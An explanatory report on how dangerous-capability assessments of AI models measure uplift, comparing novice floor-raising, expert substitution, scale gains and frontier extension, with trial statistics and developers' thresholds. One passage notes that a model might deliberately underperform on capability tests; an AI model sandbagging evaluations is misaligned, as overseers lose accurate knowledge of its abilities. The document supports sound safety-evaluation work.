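# Raising novices to expert level or surpassing the best experts: two kinds of capability gain in dangerous capability assessments

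## What is the difference between raising the floor and extending the frontier?

Dangerous capability assessments test whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers usually run them before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual reasoning. The developer works out how an attacker might misuse the model, sets a capability threshold (the level of ability at which that misuse could occur) and ties the threshold to a score on a test. If the model scores below that score, the developer can argue that the misuse is implausible and that safeguards against it are unnecessary.

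A high score is harder to interpret. "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability," Carter Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He says a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. Assessors therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person or team does with the model than with a stated set of other tools. That set is called the counterfactual baseline.

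The baseline is usually the internet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as comparisons between people who have an AI system and people who have, for example, only internet access. The choice of baseline affects the measured uplift a good deal, because a model that repeats what anyone could find with a search engine adds almost nothing over the internet but a lot over a shelf of textbooks. The internet also changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so people in the "internet only" group may be getting help from AI too.

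Organisations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The paper proposes reporting results in a standard sentence that always names the population, the task and the counterfactual.

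*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift as how much more a non-expert can plan or carry out with a model than with public tools alone. This definition is clear and measurable, but it excludes experts who become more dangerous with the model's help.

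### Two effects, and two kinds of tool

Sandbrink (2023) gave an early explanation of why that might matter in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He argued that two classes of AI would add to the risk of biological misuse in different ways. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from text and can explain, plan and advise. Biological design tools, also called biological AI models, learn from biological data such as protein sequences and help scientists predict or design.

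Sandbrink thought language models would mainly make existing knowledge and abilities easier to access. They can teach a subject at the user's level, combine scattered sources, help with planning, and help troubleshoot laboratory work. Later they might do scientific work with little human input. All of this would let more people use what specialists already know, without requiring a model to discover anything. Sandbrink left open how much better language models are than a search engine, and how far a lack of tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that people gain at the bench and struggle to put into words) would still hold a beginner back.

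He thought design tools, by contrast, would do little for beginners because they were hard to use, but might let sophisticated groups make things no one had been able to make. He expected them to raise the "ceiling of capabilities", and with it the worst harm a biological attack could do. He also expected them to make biological weapons more attractive to states by making their effects more predictable.

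A four-panel schematic sums up the argument by showing capability for biological misuse across the whole range of actors, assuming no safeguards.

- In the panel for the present, most individuals have no access to biological agents, and only a few actors could cause harm on a large scale.
- With language models added, capability rises across the range, but the top is unlikely to move much.
- With design tools added, the top rises.
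- With both, the top rises and a significant number of individuals can reach it.

The drawing is an illustration with no data behind it, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". The language-model panel shows gains across the spectrum of actors, including experts, but Sandbrink claimed that language models would probably not take the best experts much further than they could already go.

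Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* applies this contrast to testing. Specialists who test a chatbot are mostly checking whether it gives non-experts something that experts already have, so the specialists can recognise a correct answer. But a biological tool might produce something previously unknown, in which case there is no answer to compare it with, and finding out whether the output is right could take experiments that are themselves dangerous.

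Sandbrink's two effects have held up better than his pairing of each with one kind of tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, keeps both effects but attributes both to general-purpose systems, especially when these work as agents that operate biological AI models. The brief is based on conversations with experts and is presented as preliminary, so it is better evidence of how developers now think than of what their models can do. Sandbrink partly anticipated this change, writing that language models would make design tools easier to use and that language models further trained on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools. It is therefore safer to classify a gain by what it does for people than by the type of software that produced it.

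### The vocabulary

Writers have several names for each effect. "Lowering barriers" and "raising the floor" name the same change, because lowering the barriers that keep unskilled people from doing a task raises the level they can reach, which is the floor. "Raising the ceiling" and "advancing the frontier" both refer to surpassing what the best experts can do.

A floor-raising gain lets less skilled people do what skilled people can already do, while a frontier-extending gain makes possible what the best human practitioners could not do before. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes both, saying that AI might enable non-experts to create existing weapons and help experts create more novel ones.

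A higher ceiling of capability does not always mean a higher ceiling of harm. Sandbrink infers the second from the first, which is reasonable for the tools he had in mind, but a model might beat every human at some laboratory calculation without making any attack worse. Raising the floor can also increase expected harm without raising the worst case, because more people are able to attempt an attack.

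### A ladder of skill

Two poles are too few for most of what assessors actually find. A student who now performs like a working professional has made a large gain. So has a working professional who now performs like one of the five best people in the world. Neither has done anything new to humanity, and yet the two cases have little in common. It helps to replace the pair with a ladder of four rungs:

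- basic training, meaning an introductory course or less;
- the competent practitioner, who does the work for a living;
- the world-leading specialist, of whom there may be a handful;
- beyond any human, where no one has yet stood.

A gain that takes someone from the first rung to the second clearly raises the floor, and a gain that puts anyone on the fourth extends the frontier. The step from the second rung to the third is harder to classify. Suppose a competent team has a laboratory, money and time, but lacks one person with a very rare skill. If a model can stand in for that person, the team no longer has to recruit them. This is expert substitution. It doesn't extend the frontier, because the best result anyone in the world can achieve is unchanged. But the people who benefit are not novices, so a test of novices might miss the effect entirely.

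Expert substitution deserves its own name because a shortage of people is an obstacle for anyone who has to work in secret. Sandbrink expected that covert programmes would benefit if individuals and small groups could do large-scale scientific work. CSIS likewise wants evaluations to measure how many people a model "removes from the workflow", as well as how much power it gives those who remain.

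A model can also produce a scale gain, which makes work cheaper, faster or more frequent without raising anyone's level of skill or the best achievable result. An expert using a model may, for example, do the same work to the same standard in a tenth of the time, or for a hundred targets instead of one. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) judge that this is mostly what specialists get from AI within their own subject, where they are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence.

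Scale gains appear in the public debate, though often under another name. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make malicious experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. That framing contrasts scale gains with floor-raising gains and omits the possibility that an expert achieves something new.

The line between a scale gain and a frontier-extending gain is blurry. If a model finishes a search in a week that would take a human team four hundred years, it matters little that the team could have done it in principle. The Frontier Model Forum treats faster analysis and coordination as one route to a higher ceiling, because they may permit work that would otherwise be "impractical or infeasible". A workable test is to count a gain as one of scale if the best practitioners could have reached the same result with the time and money that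 a real organisation might give them.

### Where the actor starts

An attacker needs more than skill, and CSIS uses a metaphor of gates and ladders to account for the other requirements. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. A ladder represents everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, materials, infrastructure, personnel, access and tools. Almost every actor starts with part of the ladder built, but a state, a criminal organisation, a laboratory and a lone expert each start with a different part. AI supplies only some of the missing rungs. For example, it may help to design an experiment without providing the materials.

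A floor-raising gain lets new actors do something that others can already do. Expert substitution supplies the one skill missing from an actor who has nearly everything else the task requires. A scale gain lets an actor who could already do the task do it sooner and more often. A frontier-extending gain lets someone do something that no one in the world could do before.

The same model can therefore help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all, and those who start with the least skill do not always gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to work in a subject they only partly know. States and groups with similar resources may see a smaller relative improvement because they are already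 capable. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, because they can combine it with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced facilities. These are judgements from a review, and no single experiment has compared all of these groups. Chan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that pre-release work on misuse routinely leaves its assumptions about the attacker implicit or specifies them inconsistently. A reader of such work may not know which kind of attacker an uplift figure applies to.

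### An example with invented scores

Suppose a novice, an expert and the best person alive each attempt a difficult task that has no maximum score, first with ordinary tools, then with imaginary model A, then with imaginary model B. The scores are invented and exclude any improvement from practice between attempts.

| | Ordinary tools | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 50 | 10 |
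| Expert | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Best person alive | 90 | 90 | 130 |
| Average | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Highest score | 90 | 90 | 130 |

Both models raise the average score from 50 to 65 and help the expert by the same small amount, so they would look equally dangerous to anyone who saw only the averages. But model A raises the novice to the expert's starting level and leaves the top score at 90, while model B does nothing for the novice and raises the best person to a score no human had reached. If a score of 50 is enough to cause some known harm, model A is the one to worry about, and the worry grows with the number of novices who might want to try. If the harm requires a score of 120, only model B makes it possible.

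The measured improvement depends on who takes the test. A trial that recruited only novices would show a fivefold improvement from model A and none from model B. Model B also provides no uplift under a definition like that of Gupta and colleagues, which covers only non-experts. A trial that tested only the world's best expert would instead show an improvement from model B and none from model A.

The choice of measure can tilt the comparison as well. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the main metric for harmful uplift:

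U = (performance of the human with AI) ÷ (performance of the human alone)

For the novice with model A, U is 50 ÷ 10, or 5. For the best person alive with model B, it is 130 ÷ 90, or about 1.4, although both gained 40 points. Researchers can compare the ratio across tasks with different units, among other advantages, but it makes a given improvement look smaller the better the person was at the start. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might aim to detect, and the best person alive would have to score 450 to reach it.

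If the novice had scored 0 without help, the ratio would have been infinite. Vaccaro and her co-authors call that result a "novel-capability flag" and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. The capability is new to the novice but may be routine for thousands of other people, so the flag marks an extreme floor-raising gain and doesn't show whether the frontier has been extended.

The same table helps explain the remaining kinds of gain, expert substitution and scale gain. Expert substitution would occur if model A added 40 points to the expert's score and 5 to the novice's, instead of the reverse. The scores would then be 15, 90 and 90. The average would still be 65 and the highest score would still be 90, but two people would reach it instead of one. A scale gain could leave every score in the first column unchanged but let the expert finish in a day what used to take her a month.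 The table would not show this gain because it has no column for time.

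## What evidence would show each kind of gain?

Floor-raising and frontier-extending gains need different evidence. To show that a model raises the floor, assessors have to compare how often unskilled people succeed with the model and without it. A single verified result can show that a model extends the frontier if the best human practitioners could not have produced it, but most of the difficulty is in proving that they could not.

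Assessors mainly use four kinds of evidence. They run uplift trials, compare a model's scores with those of people who took the same test (the human baseline), ask experts to rate the model's help, and observe how people use deployed models.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to work with a model or without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause.

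Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should rely much more on such trials. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, test the model by itself. When people take part in an evaluation, they usually judge the model's output rather than try to use it. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, tends to stop once harmful text appears, before anyone learns whether a user could have acted on the text or got as far with a search engine.

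They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with their usual tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Many trials omit the model-alone condition, but it shows whether the person contributes anything. The paper expresses this as a second ratio, for synergy:

S = (performance of the human with AI) ÷ (the better of human alone and AI alone)

The imaginary model B from the previous section raised the best person alive from 90 to 130. If model B scored 130 by itself, S would be 1, and the person would only be passing on its work. If it scored 60 by itself, S would be 130 ÷ 90, or about 1.4. Reaching 130 would then require both the model and a very rare expert, so far fewer people could do it than in the first case.

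Trials need a lot of people when success is rare. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with internet access alone, and researchers want to know whether a model doubles that to 10%. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that a model with no effect would produce a false alarm, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

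n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to see.

Few trials have 430 people per group, and even a laboratory trial with 153 novices falls far short. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. With 55 people in each of two groups, the chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% is only about 17%. The model would have to raise completion to roughly 23% for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

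Vaccaro and her co-authors want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Detecting the same doubling with that power would take about 715 people per group. Detecting a fivefold effect, as in their example, would take only about 76 per group (here, for a rise from 5% to 25%), but a study of that size would miss a doubling almost four times in five. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. A developer who wants to claim that a model adds little should show that its effect lies within limits set in advance, which requires a separate statistical test.

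Paskov and colleagues heard about several problems besides sample size. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students and professionals stand in for them. A study usually covers one route to harm, and finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on others. Participants in the control group may secretly use AI, and the developer may update the model halfway through. People also get better at using AI, so a trial run today may underestimate how much the same model would help the same people in six months. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model may seem to add only a little because researchers keep updating the comparison tools, while the total help available grows a great deal.

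A trial with novices, however large, would not show whether a model can help the best experts do more than they already can. Researchers choose tasks that specialists already know how to do, because they would struggle to grade attempts at anything else. Even if every novice succeeded, the model might add nothing to what experts can do, and it might still help a leading specialist do something new if all the novices failed. A trial with leading specialists would test this more directly, but it could not recruit hundreds of participants in a field that has only a handful of them.

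### Deciding who is a novice and how much uplift matters

A trial can be conclusive only if someone first defines who counts as a novice and how large an effect must be to count. Safety policies often leave this undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, criticizes Amazon's policy for referring to "material uplift" without giving a number.

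In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published Threshold Exceedance Criteria meant to fill such gaps, and tried them out with 527 participants and an unreleased model. They define a non-expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal" technical education. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts of the study, participants needed to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear part required no courses and allowed at most two.

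The study left out complete beginners because they would be unable to act on the model's advice. It left out skilled people partly because their existing ability might inflate the measured effect. That worry seems misplaced in a trial with a control group, since skilled participants without the model would show how much skill achieves by itself. The other, better reason was that most safety policies focus on whether a model lets people pose a threat who otherwise could not. But a study designed to answer that question cannot detect expert substitution.

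Participants wrote plans for an attack on paper, and 67 specialists rated them without knowing which plans had involved the model. The researchers separated two kinds of help:

- *Generative uplift* is help in creating a plan. They measured it by comparing plans that people wrote with the model from the start with plans that others wrote using an ordinary search engine.
- *Revisionist uplift* is help in improving an existing plan. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, and the researchers compared the two versions.

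No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from a second day's work.

To count as material, an effect had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale for both creating and revising plans. A model that only helped people create plans would not meet this rule, although the study found that the two kinds of uplift can move in opposite directions. The researchers also made the significance test stricter to account for the number of comparisons, a practice that Vaccaro and her co-authors warn can hide real risks.

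Material uplift appeared only in the radiological domain, although the specialists rated 19% to 69% of model-assisted plans, depending on the domain, as reflecting expert-level instruction. After the developer added safeguards, the researchers retested the model and it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured only how experts judged the quality of the planning.

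### Scores against a human baseline

Comparing a model with people who took the same test is cheaper than running a trial, and researchers can repeat the comparison for every new model. The comparison shows whether the model can do a task as well as those particular people, so the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. It also warns that small samples produce unreliable baselines.

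Baselines are especially easy to misread near the frontier, because the best person who took a test is seldom the best person in the field. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, compares its models with 57 people on a test of biological sequence design. Suppose a field has 5,000 practitioners and researchers draw 57 of them at random. If all 5,000 stood in order of ability, the 57 would divide the other 4,943 into 58 stretches, counting the stretch above the best participant and the one below the worst. On average each stretch would contain about 85 people. So about 85 people would outrank the best participant, whose expected rank is:

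(5,000 + 1) ÷ (57 + 1) ≈ 86

The chance that the sample includes the best person is 57 in 5,000, or about 1%. The chance that it includes anyone from the top ten is about 11%.

The 5,000 is an invented figure, and real recruitment is not random. Researchers who look for strong candidates will find better ones than a random draw would, although the most eminent specialists may also be the least willing to sit a test. Rank also doesn't measure how far apart people are, so the 86th best might score almost as well as the best. Still, a model that beats every participant might score below someone who wasn't tested.

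Many baselines are much smaller. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, and at least two experts attempted each task. The better of two people drawn at random from 5,000 would rank about 1,667th on average. *TasteVal* instead recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience from organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. It also paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started, which gave them a fairer chance than experts get in many tests.

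The scoring rule can also prevent a test from detecting better-than-human performance. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), some tasks had no known correct answer, so the researchers used a scientist's solution as the reference and passed an AI agent if its results were close enough. This is a sensible way to test whether a scientist could hand over the work. But a better solution might fail for being too different from the scientist's, and even if it passed, it would get no extra credit.

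A model can beat experts on a test without making a novice capable. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and were asked to identify the condition and decide what to do. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any source they liked. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes misled them (Nature Asia, 2026).

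Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial also concerned medicine, where members of the public may have little time or motivation to persist. So the gap may be a different size for a determined attacker using a current model. But the trial shows that such a gap can exist, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

### Expert ratings

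Experts can rate work that has no simple right answer, such as a research plan. They can also ask follow-up questions and notice errors that a fixed test would not detect. In its September 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a scale on which specialists rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it supplied insights that few experts could provide.

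This scale suits expert substitution well because it measures whose help the model could replace. It is less suited to the frontier because its top score, 4, corresponds to a world-leading expert, and a model that surpassed all such experts would also receive a 4. Gupta and her co-authors include a "Beyond Expert-Level" rating, but their reference point is an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and many people exceed that level.

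Ratings also depend on who gives them. Among the chemistry experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1, two found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it a 0. An average would hide that disagreement, and with so few raters it is hard to tell whether the third was unusually strict, asked different questions or saw a flaw the others missed. An expert who finds a model's advice excellent may also be able to spot mistakes in it that a novice could not. High ratings from specialists are therefore weak evidence that a model makes novices more capable, unless novices produced the work being rated.

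### Observation of real use

Real incidents involve real motives, obstacles and defenders, which no experiment can fully reproduce. But a confirmed case of misuse rarely shows what the person could have done without the model, and investigators may not know how skilled the person was. They also see only the cases that are detected.

People had already misused AI for cyberattacks, but it was unclear how the growing risk was distributed across attackers with different levels of skill, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK AI Security Institute therefore commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 participants to study lower-skilled attackers.

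Developers can observe legitimate use much more closely. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the company's researchers mainly because its staff used the model extensively in their daily work and found that it wasn't good enough. This evidence covers long, messy projects that a short test would leave out. But outsiders cannot check this internal evidence, and a developer has no comparable daily experience of building weapons.

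### Does failing a test reassure more than passing one alarms?

Most tests of dangerous capability check for something an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. A model that cannot answer questions about a subject is unlikely to guide a novice through practical work in it, so a low score is good evidence that the model could not provide that help. A high score is weaker evidence that it could, because the novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

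Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that if a novice using a model performs well below expert level on key tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains. This inference assumes that people well below expert level could not cause unacceptable harm, and that the assessors brought out the model's full ability. The second assumption could fail if the model refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, or if a later tool lets it pass a test it now fails.

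When a model passes a test, its developer can always reply that the test was too easy or too artificial, and replace it with a harder one. Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging risk from its strongest models, and combines them with expert judgement. It has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models exceeded the highest human baselines. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that assessments at this level have drifted from formal tests to "what are largely vibe checks". Anthropic's reasoning is sound for any single test, but if it applies to every test, no result could ever count as alarming. It therefore helps to decide beforehand what result would justify action.

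The same objection applies to uplift trials, but less strongly. Even a clear success leaves some doubt, since researchers use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task and may supply a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. But a trial does test whether good answers make people more capable. How informative it is depends largely on its size.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, meaning it would double novices' completion rate from 5% to 10%, and that the others have no effect. Suppose also that 99% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass a knowledge test. Among 1,000 models, 99 dangerous and 450 harmless ones would pass, so a model that passes has an 18% chance (99 in 549) of being dangerous. Of the 451 models that fail, only one would be dangerous. The table compares this test with trials of two sizes, where the alarming result is a statistically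 significant rise in completion.

| Evidence | Chance of danger after a reassuring result | Chance of danger after an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 0.2% | 18% |
| Trial with 55 people per group | 9% | 43% |
| Trial with 430 people per group | 2% | 78% |

As the objection predicts, failing the knowledge test almost rules out danger, while passing it still leaves danger unlikely. In the small trial, by contrast, a positive result is a serious warning, but finding no effect barely changes the initial 10% because the trial would probably have missed a real effect. The large trial is informative whether or not it finds an effect. These figures assume that the trial's task represents the real one, and any mismatch would weaken the evidence from either result.

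A trial can also find that the model adds little because novices can already do the task without it. In that case, most people in both groups succeed, and the small difference between the groups doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

### Proof at the frontier

Near the frontier, assessors run short of people qualified to judge. If only five people in the world fully understand a problem, a panel of ordinary specialists may mistake a brilliant proposal for a bad one, or be impressed by a proposal that one of the five would reject at once. The five may be unavailable, work for the developer, or disagree with each other. If a model has surpassed them, even they may be unable to tell.

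Work that nobody has done before has no answer key, as Halstead noted of biological tools. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which asks how people could assess systems on tasks they cannot complete themselves, warns, "We will not be able to rely on human verification of solutions forever." There are partial solutions. Some results are much easier to check than to produce. If a program is supposed to run in half the time, for example, assessors can time it. In experimental science, they can ask a model to predict unpublished measurements and compare its predictions with the real values. This method cannot test a new design that nobody has built.

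To show that a model surpasses the best experts, an assessor must verify its result and also show that the best people could not have achieved it. A task may be uncompleted only because no one has tried it. Decades of published failures on a well-known problem are strong evidence of a human limit, but the failure of two hired experts in an afternoon is weak evidence, particularly if the model had more time, computing power or attempts than they did.

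## Which of the two do safety policies set thresholds for?

In their safety policies, AI developers describe in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For biology, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for raising the abilities of novices and an upper one that is closer to replacing experts. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern scale and how much a model can do without people, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold. None of these thresholds requires a model to surpass every human.

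The exact wording matters because people at both companies must judge whether a model fits a written description, and neither company lets a test score settle the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. OpenAI does set scores in advance but uses them as a first screen. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, explains that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. Staff then weigh the scores alongside red teaming, expert advice and outside evaluations.

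### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The last column is an interpretation, because neither company uses the ladder of skill.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Stated baseline | Rung or kind of gain |
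|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None | Basic training to competent practitioner |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy new weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Competent practitioner to world-leading specialist |
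| OpenAI, High biology | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Basic training to competent practitioner |
| OpenAI, Critical biology, condition A | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | None | World-leading specialist, or beyond any human |
| OpenAI, Critical biology, condition B | No one: the model operates equipment itself | Produce a regulated or new threat with no human involved | None | Autonomy |
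| OpenAI, High cyber | Not specified | Run cyber operations without the bottlenecks that now limit their scale | None | Scale gain |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber, condition A | No one: the model uses software tools itself | Find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems | None | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber, condition B | Anyone who can state a broad goal | Have the model plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | None | Autonomy, possibly beyond any human |

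### Novices and known weapons

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biological thresholds are similar but could lead to different verdicts on the same model. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background, so a mechanical engineer would count. OpenAI specifies a relevant background, so the same engineer might not. Anthropic's threshold also requires that novices be able to deploy a weapon as well as make or obtain it, while OpenAI's requires only that they be able to create one. A model that helped only with creation could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

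Trials do not always recruit the people the thresholds describe. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a degree in the relevant subject, but a biology graduate fits both companies' descriptions. If graduates get more help from a model than people who have taken a single course, a trial like theirs would underestimate the gain the thresholds are meant to detect.

Neither company says how large the gain must be. Anthropic refers to models that "significantly help" and OpenAI to "meaningful counterfactual assistance". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If one million people had the right background, 0.01% of them would be 100 people, a serious number of potential attackers. But at that rate, researchers would have to give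 the model to about 30,000 novices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one succeed. Uplift trials can therefore test the threshold only if it means that a sizeable share of novices succeed.

OpenAI defines the baseline more precisely. It compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Fixing the year avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a baseline that keeps moving. If each year's best model raised the share of novices who could complete a task by three percentage points, the fifth model would be only three points above its predecessor but fifteen above the 2021 baseline.

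The drawback is that nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Search engines now include AI, so a trial whose control group uses today's internet is likely to understate the uplift that OpenAI's threshold refers to.

### A substitute for one of hundreds

Anthropic's upper threshold describes expert substitution almost exactly. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the rare human expertise that Anthropic calls "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic restates this as a claim about a team. With the model, a well-resourced team could do all the work from design to deployment, although it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain most of the terms:

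- A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it has in mind the sort of team that a real attacker could realistically assemble.
- A small number of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- The weapons must have the potential to cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world in which the team has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

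The threshold is lower than the phrase "world-leading" suggests because of how many specialists it covers. If there are 300 such people, a model that is as useful to the team as the 300th best crosses the threshold, even though 299 people are still better. The third rung of the ladder of skill includes only a handful of people, so Anthropic's threshold is a little below that rung and well below the frontier.

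The model doesn't have to equal the specialist in every respect either, because the team already knows a good deal. The team only has to do as well with the model as it would with the specialist. A model with obvious gaps might therefore meet the threshold if people with recent PhDs could fill them, but if the team could not turn the model's knowledge into results, even one that knew more than any specialist might fall short. Neither tests of the model alone nor trials with novices can show how such a team would perform. The most direct experiment would give the model to some teams, a specialist to others, and only 2023 models to the rest.

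Fixing the baseline at 2023 matters here for a reason that doesn't apply to novices. Suppose Anthropic instead compared each new model with those already on the market. Once one model could replace the specialist, a team would no longer need to recruit anyone, with or without the next model. The next model would therefore not cross the threshold, even if it were far more capable.

### How Anthropic's upper threshold changed

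In March 2025, Anthropic added an upper threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in version 2.1 of its policy. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the threshold applied to models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". The people such models would help were already far from novices, since even a modest state programme employs scientists.

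In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limited the upper threshold to new chemical and biological weapons and no longer mentioned states. The threshold applied to models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons also had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

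The current wording dates from version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic listed five changes when it published version 3.4 in July, and none concerned weapons.

Across these versions, the actor changed from a state to a private team, which made the threshold relevant to many more potential attackers. The model's required contribution changed from substantial or significant help to replacing a specific kind of person. The general description never required the model to do something that no human could.

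### The dispute over the May 2026 revision

Anthropic wrote in its update log that it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to the same harm. He accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about "looking only at that path".

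The effect of the revision is easiest to see by applying both versions to some imaginary models. All of them help with new weapons.

| Imaginary model | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a world-leading specialist, with potential harm about as great as COVID-19 | Not covered | Covered |
| Lets an expert-backed team work twice as fast but replaces no one, with potential harm far beyond COVID-19 | Covered, if doubling the speed counts as significant help | Not covered |
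| Takes a team that already has a world-leading specialist beyond what any specialist could do, with potential harm far beyond COVID-19 | Covered | Not covered, if read literally |

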